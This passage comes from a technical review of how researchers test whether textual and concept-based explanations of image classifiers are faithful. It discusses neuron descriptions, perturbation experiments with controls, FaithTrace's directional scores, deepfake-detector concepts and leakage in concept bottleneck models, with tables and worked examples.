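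*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to the same descriptions. In its method, a language model proposes a phrase, Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of it, and the neuron's average response guides the next proposal, usually for ten rounds. The paper compared this method with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, the last of which uses a language model to summarise captions of the images that activate a neuron most. The table averages the paper's results for four convolutional networks and leaves out two transformers, on which a software fault affected Describe-and-Dissect.

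| Method | CoSy AUC (generated pictures) | Correlation (photographs, labels from SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect comes last on generated pictures but is level with the best on photographs. LINE does well on both, but its CoSy score is somewhat inflated because LINE searches for phrases with the same image generator that CoSy uses to test them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its results on photographs hardly changed.

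The correlations are hard to compare between studies. For CLIP-Dissect on the same layer of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, Oikarinen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.19 with SigLIP's labels, while Zaigrajew and colleagues measured 0.03. Differences in the vocabulary, the choice of neurons or the way SigLIP's output is turned into a label may explain the gap. Comparisons within a study are safer. On that layer, Oikarinen and colleagues found that MILAN again did badly, with a correlation of 0.09, the lowest of the eight methods that give each neuron a single description. MILAN's phrases are therefore weak evidence of what the neurons in Wojciechowski and colleagues' explanations responded to.

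## Experiments that change the image or the model

Experiments that change the image or the model test whether an explanation is faithful. If a concept moved the classifier towards its answer, removing the concept should lower the score of that class, and strengthening it should raise the score. Researchers can change the photograph, for example by covering the brambling's orange breast, or they can intervene inside the model by switching off neurons, shifting the features or overwriting concept scores.

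A fall in the score is not enough on its own, because almost any damage to an image can make a classifier less confident. Suppose a classifier gives "brambling" a probability of 90%, and a white patch over the breast lowers it to 50%. If a patch of the same size over the belly lowers it to 60%, then 30 of the 40 points come from having a white patch on the bird, and only 10 are specific to the breast:

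specific effect = fall after removing the named concept − fall after a control change of the same size = 40 − 30 = 10 points

In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) studied six detectors that score surveillance videos for unusual events, such as robberies. Their system describes a video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, regenerates the video's features with part of the graph missing, and records how much the detector's score changes. As a control, they removed the same number of random items. Removing the chains that lead to an outcome changed all six detectors' scores far more than the random removals did, even though both altered the features by about the same amount.

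They also found that a badly designed test can create the difference it is supposed to measure. When they trained the feature generator to make features with the relevant content differ from those without it, the detectors' scores depended on how much the features had changed, not on which content was missing.

### Covering what the text mentions

In 2024, Wojciechowski and colleagues tested their neuron-based explanations on ImageNet photographs. The classifier was ResNet18, a small convolutional network that classified only 41.4% of the validation images correctly. They compared their explanations with sentences from NLX-GPT and captions from Show, Attend and Tell, an older system that describes images without using any information about the classifier.

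In the covering experiment, people read an explanation and placed white rectangles over the parts of the image that it gave as reasons, up to half of the total area. In the highlighting experiment, they covered everything except those parts. In the neuron experiment, they used the explanation to pick up to five influential neurons from a list with MILAN's descriptions, and the researchers switched those neurons off. The table gives the share of predictions that changed and, in brackets, the average fall in the probability of the original class, in percentage points.

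| Source of the text | Covering (higher is better) | Highlighting (lower is better) | Switching off neurons (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 50% (26) | 80% (38) | 20% (6) |
| NLX-GPT | 60% (30) | 84% (40) | 19% (7) |
| Neuron pipeline | 88% (46) | 66% (26) | 66% (34) |

The neuron pipeline did best in all three experiments, but the two image experiments have no control with rectangles in random places. The pipeline's texts are much longer than the others and name more parts of the image. Its lakeside explanation, for example, mentions the upper half, the lower half and several corners. People who follow such a text may cover more of the image, which makes the prediction more likely to change. In the highlighting experiment, they would leave more of the image visible, so a change would be less likely. Both results would then favour the pipeline even if its texts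 were no more faithful. Wojciechowski and colleagues don't report how much area people covered for each method, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

The highlighting result is also modest in absolute terms. When the classifier could process only the parts of an image that the pipeline's text mentioned, it still changed its answer for two thirds of the images. Either the text left out evidence that the classifier needed, or the white rectangles themselves changed its answers. With an accuracy of 41.4%, the classifier probably makes many decisions by narrow margins, and those change easily.

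The researchers also ran the pipeline again on images with parts covered. On average, 78% of the neurons in the new explanations differed from those in the original explanations. This shows that the explanations respond to changes in the image, but without a random control it does not show that they respond to the removal of the right evidence.

### Patches make unnatural images

A photograph with white rectangular patches is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so its prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the missing content. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the choice of patch matters. The study used a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes, and heat maps marking the regions that supposedly mattered for each prediction. For each heat map, the researchers removed the regions in order of importance,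 5% at a time, and averaged the transformer's confidence across all steps. A lower average indicates a better heat map, because removing the most important regions first should make the confidence fall quickly. As a control, they removed regions in random order.

| How the researchers removed a region | Random order | Best heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Black patch | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| White patch | 0.409 | 0.332 |
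| Patch with the image's lowest brightness | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Leaving the region out of the transformer's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best heat map was barely better than chance. When the researchers left regions out of the calculation instead, the same kind of heat map was clearly better. Their black was darker than anything in the test images, and they suspect that these unnatural values disturbed the model regardless of where the patch was. The study covers a single classifier with an accuracy of only 57%, but crude patches can probably make good explanations look useless in other tests too. Leaving regions out works for transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, but a convolutional network like the ResNet18 needs a value at every point.

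The outline of a patch can also distort the result, because a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev list several remedies from earlier research on heat maps. One is to retrain the classifier on images with the content removed, so that patches are no longer unusual. But the retrained classifier is a different model from the one that made the decision.

Another option is to edit the image with a generative model. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to fill the removed region with plausible content. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses an image-editing model to remove a concept from pictures of a class, then measures how much the class probability falls. The removal counts as successful if the fall is accompanied by a change in the concept's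 measured importance.

An editing model may make changes beyond its instructions, such as smoothing the feathers or altering the bill when told to remove the orange breast. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a suitable control, in which the same editor has to reproduce the image without changing its content. If the prediction changes after such an edit, the editor's side effects caused the change.

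### Two phrases, one region

Even perfectly removing a region of the image can't separate concepts that occupy the same place. In an example from Yamauchi and colleagues, covering a snake removes both "snake body" and "scaly texture", so both phrases get nearly the same score even if the classifier uses only the texture. They add that concepts defined by a relation between parts have no single region to cover. Patch tests are therefore biased towards explanations that name compact objects.

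The same team had used a test of this kind in 2025 for TEXTER, its method for translating the most influential neurons into text. The test used 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which many images show several objects. The program CLIPSeg scored how well each part of the image matched the explanation. The researchers then deleted the best-matching parts step by step, or inserted them the same way into a blank image, and averaged the predicted class's score over the steps. The table shows their results averaged over five networks.

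| Source of the phrases | Score while inserting (higher is better) | Score while deleting (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the candidate list | 0.455 | 0.305 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.458 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.485 | 0.275 |

Text-To-Concept does no better here than random phrases. TEXTER beats both on all five networks, but only by about 0.03. Part of that lead may come from describing the right object. When a photograph contains a person and a television, the candidate list includes phrases for both, so a random explanation of "person" will often describe the television. Any phrase about the person would score higher, whether or not the classifier used the feature it describes.

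The main evaluation of TEXTER is less informative. TEXTER uses CLIP to pick the phrases that best match its concept images, and Yamauchi and colleagues then used CLIP to score each method's phrases against the same images. On ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, Text-To-Concept 0.207 and random phrases 0.205. When they compared the phrases with the original ImageNet photographs instead, Text-To-Concept scored 0.317, TEXTER 0.311 and random phrases 0.308. Each method came first when the comparison used the images it had selected its phrases to match. The researchers acknowledge that these scores measure agreement in meaning, not causal influence on the decision, and write that reliable tests for textual explanations "remain underdeveloped".

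### Switching off neurons

Switching off neurons leaves the photograph unchanged, so it avoids strange-looking images. It also distinguished the methods most clearly in the experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues. Switching off the neurons that people chose after reading the pipeline's text changed 66% of predictions, compared with about 20% for the other texts. With the pipeline, each additional neuron increased the effect, while with NLX-GPT or the captions, the first neuron had a small effect and further neurons added almost nothing.

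However, the comparison favors the pipeline, because its text is based on MILAN's descriptions and participants chose from a list that also used them. Participants who read the pipeline's text could match the words directly, whereas those who read an NLX-GPT sentence had to guess which descriptions came closest.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the descriptions are true. If MILAN had described the neuron for gushing water as "guitars", the text would mention guitars, a reader would pick the "guitars" neuron from the list, and switching it off would still change the prediction. So the 66% is good evidence that the pipeline finds influential neurons and that readers can identify them from the text, but not that those neurons respond to what their descriptions name. MILAN's descriptions did poorly when tested with generated pictures and real photographs.

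Five researchers who had published on explainable AI and five non-experts also rated the texts from 1 to 5. The pipeline's texts averaged 3.07 for being convincing, compared with 2.25 for NLX-GPT and 2.08 for the captions. For insight into the decision, the averages were 3.17, 2.21 and 1.94, respectively. The captions were the easiest to understand, averaging 4.32 compared with 3.71 for the pipeline's texts. These ratings measure plausibility, and the best averages for being convincing and giving insight are close to the middle of the scale.

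### What the language model leaves out

Crowdworkers judged only 58% of GPT-4's rewrites of the pipeline's output good enough overall. When Llama 3 70B wrote the texts, the share with invented content rose from 8% to 46% and the share with omissions from 44% to 64%, but the share judged good enough stayed at 58%. Wojciechowski and colleagues think some crowdworkers were too strict about omissions. The unchanged 58% also suggests that the overall judgements hardly reflect invented content, which matters more than omissions to someone who wants to know what the classifier did.

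Some omissions are deliberate. The instructions tell the language model to leave out detected objects that don't fit the class, such as "animal heads" for the class "dentist", and never to mention that it has done so. This makes the text more plausible but less faithful. If a neuron for animal heads did push the classifier towards "dentist", that would be a sign of a fault, and a developer would want to know about it.

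The language model can also make an odd-looking reason seem plausible. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture "volcano", and according to the explanation it had identified a gusher of water, "which could be interpreted as lava". The neuron's description mentions only water, so the language model added the remark about lava to make the evidence fit the class.

### Moving the features towards a text

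FaithTrace, a method Yamauchi and colleagues introduced in 2026, ranks phrases by the influence score, which requires a direction in the classifier's feature space for each phrase. It does not use patches or switch anything off.

To find this direction, FaithTrace starts from Text-To-Concept's score for a text t, in which h(z) = Wz + b is the affine map from the classifier's features to CLIP:

s = cos(h(z), E_text(t))

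The gradient of s with respect to z is the direction in which a small change of the features increases this similarity fastest. For an affine map, it is

v_t = Wᵀ (t̂ − s ĥ) / ‖Wz + b‖

Here t̂ and ĥ are the embeddings of the text and the image, scaled to length 1. Subtracting s ĥ removes the part of the text embedding that points in the same direction as the image embedding. Multiplying by Wᵀ maps the rest into the classifier's feature space. FaithTrace then scales v_t to length 1 to get the direction v̂_t.

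The influence score is the change in the logit of class c after a small step ε in this direction:

I = g_c(z + ε v̂_t) − g_c(z) ≈ ε ∇g_c(z) · v̂_t

The gradient ∇g_c(z) gives the slope of the logit with respect to each feature. Its dot product with the direction towards the text is the directional derivative, the slope of the logit in that direction. FaithTrace calculates this slope for all 130 candidate phrases and outputs those with the largest positive values.

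Suppose a classifier has only two features, and the gradient of the brambling logit is (3, 1). Let "orange breast" have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "seeds on the ground" the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The slopes are

orange breast: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

seeds on the ground: 3 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = −1.0

A step of 0.1 towards "orange breast" raises the brambling logit by about 0.26, while the same step towards the seeds lowers it by about 0.10. FaithTrace would therefore cite the breast, even if CLIP matched the photograph more closely to the seeds.

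Yamauchi and colleagues also use this slope to grade explanations, in which case they call it the directional score. A negative score means that the phrase pointed towards a lower logit for the predicted class. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which each method's top phrase had a negative score.

| Network | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
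| ResNet-18 | 83% | 44% | 31% | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | 86% | 39% | 25% | 4% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 77% | 35% | 30% | 2% |
| ViT | 62% | 42% | 27% | 1% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 79% | 49% | 63% | 4% |

FaithTrace is almost certain to score well, because it picks the phrase with the highest score and the table reports that score. Its top phrase can have a negative score only if all 130 candidates do. The figures for the other methods are more useful because those methods don't select by this score. If the score is valid, Text-To-Concept's top reason counts against the prediction for more than a third of the images, for every network. TEXTER does better than Text-To-Concept on four of the networks and worse on the fifth.

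The column for random phrases casts some doubt on the score itself. These phrases come from the candidate list, which language models wrote to suit the predicted class, so moves towards them should usually raise the logit, yet most lower it. Yamauchi and colleagues treat a negative score as a sign that the phrase doesn't support the prediction. The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings may also explain the negative scores. A move towards any text is partly a move towards texts in general, which may lower the logit whatever the phrase means. Scoring phrases unrelated to the class, such as "chili peppers" for a brambling, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

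### Larger steps

A class logit can rise while the classifier becomes less sure of its answer, because other logits may rise faster. The researchers' second measure, the influence curve, takes this into account. It uses the margin between the predicted class and its closest competitor, converted into a confidence between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

In the brambling photograph, the brambling logit of 6.1 and the chaffinch logit of 3.0 give a margin of 3.1 and a confidence of 0.957. If a step towards "small bird" raised the brambling logit by 1.0 and the chaffinch logit by 1.3, the directional score would be positive, but the margin would shrink to 2.8 and the confidence to 0.943.

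For the curve, Yamauchi and colleagues moved the features towards and away from the phrase, in six steps of 1% to 32% of their length, and recorded how much the confidence rose or fell. With three phrases per image on ResNet-50, the rises over all six steps added up to 0.032 for FaithTrace, 0.010 for TEXTER and almost nothing for Text-To-Concept and random phrases. The falls added up to 0.048 for FaithTrace, 0.022 for TEXTER, 0.010 for Text-To-Concept and 0.009 for random phrases. FaithTrace again had the largest effect, but it averaged less than one percentage point per step on this network. Effects were larger on some of the other networks. Confidence that is already near 1 has little room to rise, which may partly explain the small rises.

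The curve is a somewhat more independent test than the directional score because it includes competing classes and larger steps, but it still moves the features along the direction that FaithTrace used to select the explanation. If the affine map or CLIP gives the wrong direction for "orange breast", the explanation and its grade share the same error. The researchers partly checked this by generating pictures that match the shifted features. A large shift towards "vibrant blue plumage" produced blue, feather-like structures, and one towards "perched on rock" produced rock-like textures. These are only a few selected examples, but they suggest that some directions correspond roughly to their descriptions.

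### Sensitivity is not the same as contribution

Even with a perfect direction, the influence score measures what would happen if the image had more of a concept, which can differ from what the concept contributed to the decision. For example, if the white rump is hidden in a photograph of a brambling and played no part in the classifier's decision, moving the features towards "white rump" could still raise the brambling logit, because white rumps are typical of bramblings. FaithTrace might then wrongly give the rump as a reason for the decision.

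The risk is real because most candidate phrases come from a language model that never receives the image. Also, many classifiers compute each logit as a weighted sum of the features, so the gradient is the list of weights for the class and is the same for every image. The image then affects the score only through the direction v̂_t, so the score may favour what is typical of the class over what is special about the image.

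FaithTrace is most useful if it can show why a classifier is wrong. In one example, a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat", which had a directional score of 0.059, while the older methods produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", with scores of about −0.01. Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so FaithTrace's explanation is credible. To confirm it, the researchers would have to replace the background and check whether the prediction changes. On 100 misclassified images per network, FaithTrace's top phrase almost never had a negative score, but this result is circular in the same way as the one for correct classifications.

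*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* uses a test that is even harder for an explanation to fail. It rebuilds CLIP's class score as a sum of concept contributions, subtracts the largest ones and reports how far the sum falls. If the two largest are 2.7 and 1.4, subtracting them must lower the sum by 4.1. The drop would be the same however CLIP arrived at its answer, so the result only repeats the numbers in the explanation. A real test would change CLIP's input or internal features and run the rest of CLIP again.

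### Transplanting concepts between faces

In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) changed the features of a deepfake detector, a classifier that labels pictures of faces as real or manipulated, and ran it again. An algorithm found 16 directions in the detector's features that serve as concepts. The researchers looked at the face regions where each direction was active, then gave it a name such as "fake-mouth" or "real-nose".

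Their method splits the features of an image into a neutral base and an amount u for each concept direction s:

features = base + u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u₁₆s₁₆

An experiment called concept cloning combined the base of one image with the concept amounts of another and fed the result into the rest of the detector. If the concepts drive the decision, the detector should give the same answer it gave for the image that supplied the amounts. It did so in 87.34% of cases.

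This figure needs a baseline, which the paper doesn't provide. About 78% of the images in the dataset are fake. If the pairs were random and the detector's answers had the same proportions, two images would get the same answer in 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of cases without any cloning. A detector that answered "fake" for every combination would agree in 78% of cases. Cloning does better than both, so the concept amounts seem to determine much of the decision, but the result is less impressive than it appears. If the researchers used equal numbers of real and fake images, the baseline would be 50% and the result much stronger.

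Vanian and colleagues also tried to correct the detector's mistakes by adding and removing concepts, and succeeded in 99.8% of cases. Here they chose each change because it would push the prediction towards the right answer. With only two possible answers, a strong enough push in many other directions might also have worked. Pushing the features equally far in random directions would show how much the concepts matter.

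One of the 16 concepts shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. It was active in 0.0% of the images, yet the detector's sensitivity to it was 0.98, among the highest. The researchers regard any concept with a sensitivity above 0.9 as a primary driver of predictions. Adding this concept to an image's features could change the detector's prediction, but the concept can't be the reason for a decision about an image in which it is absent.

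The concept names are less well supported than the cloning result. Cloning moves directions and can succeed whatever the researchers call them, so its success doesn't show that the names are correct. The concept "fake-forehead" is active in 99.9% of the real test images and overlaps most with hair, while "fake-neck" is active in 97% of the real images. Telling a court that an image is "fake, because of the forehead" would be misleading even if the underlying direction had influenced the detector.

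### When corrections do less harm

In a concept bottleneck model, correcting a concept score is also an intervention. A radiologist who sees that the model has misjudged the edge of a breast lesion can enter the right value, and the model computes a new diagnosis. Corrections can make predictions worse, as they did for automatically labelled concepts in the robot benchmark, so researchers have trained models to limit this harm. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such models make better use of corrections.

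They measured the loss of each prediction, −ln p, where p is the probability of the right class. Harm H is the average increase in loss over all corrections, counting a correction that helps as zero. Useful gain G is the average decrease, counting a correction that hurts as zero. Together they give

loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

Suppose one correction raises the probability of the right diagnosis from 50% to 80%, and another lowers it from 80% to 70%. If a second model starts from the same predictions but its logits move only half as far, both the harm and the gain shrink:

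| Model | Loss before | Harm | Useful gain | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.458 | 0.067 | 0.235 | 0.290 |
| Half response | 0.458 | 0.030 | 0.144 | 0.344 |

The half response causes less than half the harm, but its predictions after correction are worse. A model that ignored corrections altogether would cause no harm, but its displayed concepts would have no influence on the diagnosis, so any explanation that cited them would be unfaithful.

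Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound. They compared models trained on the average loss over possible corrections with models trained on the worst-case loss. Both started from the same uncorrected predictions, so any difference came from the response to corrections. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced harm but sacrificed more useful gain. The table gives the results for models trained and tested on the same collection of images.

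| Collection | Harm avoided | Useful gain lost | Increase in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

They also tested a penalty for harmful corrections on the CUB birds, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts. For all 80 lists, the penalty reduced harm but increased the loss after partial correction. Nearly all of that increase was present before anyone corrected a concept. Corrections look safer when a model's initial predictions are worse, because those predictions have less room to deteriorate.

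To remove this effect, the researchers froze the starting predictions and trained only the response to corrections. With the penalty, 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the useful gain remained. The researchers then scaled both models' responses to cause the same harm on the fitting data. On new images, the two models' average harm, gain and loss after a single correction differed by less than 0.0005, so on average the penalty did little more than make the response smaller.

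The control is a model with an equally weak response. It serves the same purpose as the random patch in an image experiment. Without this control, lower harm would look like evidence that the model uses its concepts better.

The 21 clinical comparisons share models and images, so they are not independent. On BUS-BRA, the models predicted every group of concepts less accurately than a program that always gives the most common answer, and better concept predictors might change the result. In one analysis of the same collection, the result reversed when both models started from the predictions of the worst-case model. In a separate test on 146 reserved cases, the loss was 0.0083 higher, in the same direction as the main result, but the 95% interval (−0.0014 to 0.0206) includes zero.

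## Whether the stated concepts account for the prediction

The concepts a model displays can be present in the photograph without accounting for its prediction. The model may compute the class from something other than the displayed concept scores, such as the hidden vectors of a CEM. Or the scores may contain information about the class that their names do not express, as when the score for "white rump" rises because there is snow in the photograph. Researchers call both problems leakage.

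### Digits without fours or fives

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a concept's score can contain information that its name doesn't describe. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset with no fours or fives. A second network used only these two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

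The scores were useful because they were graded. Some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others, and this resemblance varies with the main way the images differ from one another. The first network never received the odd/even labels, so leakage can occur without joint training.

Joint training makes the problem worse, especially when a concept is missing from the list. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the CBM had concepts for only two of them. Those two facts settle the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the two concepts alone give an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also contained information about the third fact.

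*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reported the same effect on knee X-rays. The researchers predicted the severity of arthritis from a single concept. With the radiologists' true value for that concept, the typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. A jointly trained CBM with one score had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, whichever concept the score was named after. Its error with all ten concepts was 0.42.

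Rounding every score to yes or no before computing the class discards the gradation but does not stop all leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits Havasi and colleagues with introducing this design, the hard CBM, in 2022. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can capture a good deal about the images. If a model learned from class-level labels, its yes/no answers alone can identify the species.

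### What the true concepts are worth

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues estimated how accurate a bird classifier should be if it uses only the listed concepts. They gave three types of classifier the 112 image-level labels that workers had recorded for each CUB photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best of the three, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

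Reported accuracy for CBMs and CEMs on the same birds is commonly 70% or more. The concepts, as people recorded them, therefore account for only about half of that accuracy.

The 37.5% is a reference point, not an upper limit. The workers made mistakes, and a yes/no label discards detail that a model may legitimately use, such as how orange a breast is. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species, so more data might have raised the figure. Class-level labels could not have served as the reference because they reveal the species.

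### The bypass gap

The next step was to find out whether the extra accuracy passes through the displayed scores. Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the species from the concept scores alone. They define the bypass gap as

bypass gap = the model's own accuracy − the probe's accuracy

The difference is 76.91 − 69.68 = 7.23 percentage points for the CEM trained on class-level labels, and 67.52 − 52.21 = 15.31 points for the CEM trained on image-level labels.

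| Labels | Model | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on scores rounded to yes/no | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 |
| Image-level | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 |
| Image-level | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 |

A weak probe would also produce a gap, so the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the CEM's hidden vectors. It reached 75.0% and 68.6%, close to the model's own accuracy. The missing information is in the vectors, which users do not see.

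The CBM's gap needs a different explanation, since the class stage of a CBM normally receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this stage was trained together with the rest of the model, while the probe was trained afterwards, which may explain some of the difference. If so, the method can produce a gap of up to 3.6 points without any bypass. The CEM's 15.3-point gap is much larger than that, but its 7.2-point gap on class-level labels is less decisive evidence of a bypass.

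The researchers also compared the CEM's displayed concepts with each species' class-level concept list. In 79.5% of the test photographs, the species with the closest list was the one the CEM had named. In the other 20.5%, someone who looked up the displayed concepts in a table of species would arrive at a different species.

Most explanations only state which concepts are present, so the rounded scores show how much of the class information an ordinary explanation would convey. With image-level labels, rounding lowers the CEM's figure from 52.2% to 38.8%, about the same as for the workers' labels. The CBM's rounded scores still give 52.1%. Its yes/no answers therefore reveal more about the species than the workers' answers do, although they disagree with the workers on a fifth of the concepts. This may be because the CBM is more consistent than the workers or because its errors depend on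 the species, but the probe results don't show which.

Even when concept scores carry no extra information about the class, the model may not use them to make its prediction. On the cartoon robots, Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much more a predicted concept reveals about the robot's type than its true value does. The result was 0.052 for the CBM, 0.098 for the CEM and 0.002 for ECBM, the design that learns concepts and classes together. ECBM's result was so low because it predicts the type from the image without using its concepts. An explanation built from those concepts could describe the robot accurately but give none of the reasons for the prediction.

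### Where the clues come from

To study the second fault, Saralajew and colleagues built models that predict the class only through a probe on the concept scores, so the prediction cannot bypass them. They varied how much of the photograph each score could depend on. ResNet50 can use the whole photograph, while a BagNet computes each feature from one small square, here 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. All four models learned from class-level labels.

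| What a score can depend on | Species accuracy from the scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33-pixel patch | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17-pixel patch | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | 16% | 76.2% |

The step from 72% to 43% is the most informative. Concept accuracy fell by only five points, but the scores lost much of their information about the species. Most of the lost information probably came from the rest of the bird and its surroundings. The later steps are harder to interpret, because tiny patches also make shapes and patterns hard to recognise. About 80% of the class-level labels are "absent", so a program that marked every concept "absent" would have a higher concept accuracy than the 9-pixel model.

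Saralajew and colleagues warn that swapping networks may change more than the patch size. They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference and conclude that the 33-pixel model's scores contain roughly as much class information as the true concepts. That comparison is loose because the model was trained on class-level labels, while the reference uses image-level labels. The same model reaches only 25% when trained on image-level labels.

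Joint training had a clearer effect. When the 33-pixel model also learned to predict the species, the species could be predicted from its scores with 55% accuracy, up from 43%, but the scores became worse descriptions of the bird, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Some of the class information has no location in the image at all. In a standard CBM, a concept score is a product of three quantities:

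score = length of the feature vector × length of the concept's weight vector × cosine of the angle between them

Only the angle between the feature vector and the concept vector reflects how well the image matches the concept. A longer feature vector pushes many scores to their extremes at once. When the researchers fixed the lengths of both vectors, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The narrower range of scores may also have made the class stage less accurate, so the drop probably overstates how much that stage relied on length.

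### Wings recognised by the head

A score from the 33-pixel model can be traced to the exact patch that produced it. CUB records where each bird's body parts are, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether the patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part. They included only concepts that were present and that the model had detected.

| Concepts about the | Near the right part, class-level training | Near the right part, image-level training |
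|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level training, the model usually locates the wing's pattern outside the wing, most often on the head, which is a good indicator of the species. Image-level training reduces this error, but the model still locates tails and legs almost as inaccurately as before.

This is firmer evidence than the heat maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, where the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. That paper suggests that the mapping methods themselves may be unsuited to concept models, and the patch model doesn't need such a method.

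The CEM has no patches to trace, so the team blurred body parts, with random areas and unrelated parts as controls. Blurring the part a concept refers to lowered the CEM's concept scores by 0.034 on average, which was 0.017 more than for a random area and 0.003 more than for an unrelated part. The same blurring changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, and a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of it.

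Blurring itself will account for some of those changed predictions, and the researchers give no matching figure for random areas. The flat scores are the stronger part of the result. Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar finding by Jeon and colleagues for label-free CBMs, whose concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was removed.

The 33-pixel model's scores fell by 0.437 in the same test, about thirteen times as much as the CEM's, but the two falls are not directly comparable because its scores are cosines between −1 and 1 and the CEM's are probabilities between 0 and 1. Dividing by the width of the range would not fix this, because probabilities near 1 barely move even when the underlying logit changes a lot. A fall from 0.999 to 0.965 is only 0.034, but the same change in the logit would take a concept from 0.60 to 0.04. Each model therefore has to be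 compared with its own controls. Blurring the right part lowered the 33-pixel model's scores by 0.355 more than blurring a random area and by 0.153 more than blurring an unrelated part, so the scores do respond to particular places. That place is often the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by 0.135.

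### Explanations in Roman law

Concept bottleneck models can classify images accurately even when the concept names have nothing to do with the images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained such models on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with either random strings of letters or terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law as concepts. Accuracy stayed above 85%. One published explanation lists "jurisprudentes" as the top concept for a photograph.

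The reason is simple algebra. In the label-free CBM and several similar designs, each concept score is a weighted sum of the network's features, and each logit is a weighted sum of the scores. Two weighted sums in a row amount to one. Suppose a network has two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best logit for a class is 3z₁ + z₂. If the concept layer computes

s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂

then the class layer can recover that logit as 2s₁ + s₂. It makes no difference whether s₁ is called "striped chest" or "jurisprudentes". With enough concepts on the list, the class layer can always do this. The contributions in the explanation add up correctly, and they still say nothing true about the image.

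Tapli and colleagues propose a nonlinear step between the features and the scores, so that the two layers no longer merge into one. Accuracy with nonsense concepts then drops by about 25 points to about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The change is useful because it makes accuracy depend on the concept list, but a model can evidently still get most answers right with meaningless concepts.

### A single number for leakage

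Debole and colleagues tried to express leakage as one number, LEAK. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. Then they train two simple classifiers on the first concept, one using its true labels and one using the model's scores, and do the same for the first two concepts, the first three, and so on. True labels of weakly related concepts should predict the class badly, so if the model's scores for those concepts predict it well, the scores contain information about the class that the true labels don't.

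With F_true and F_model for the F1 scores of the two classifiers at each step:

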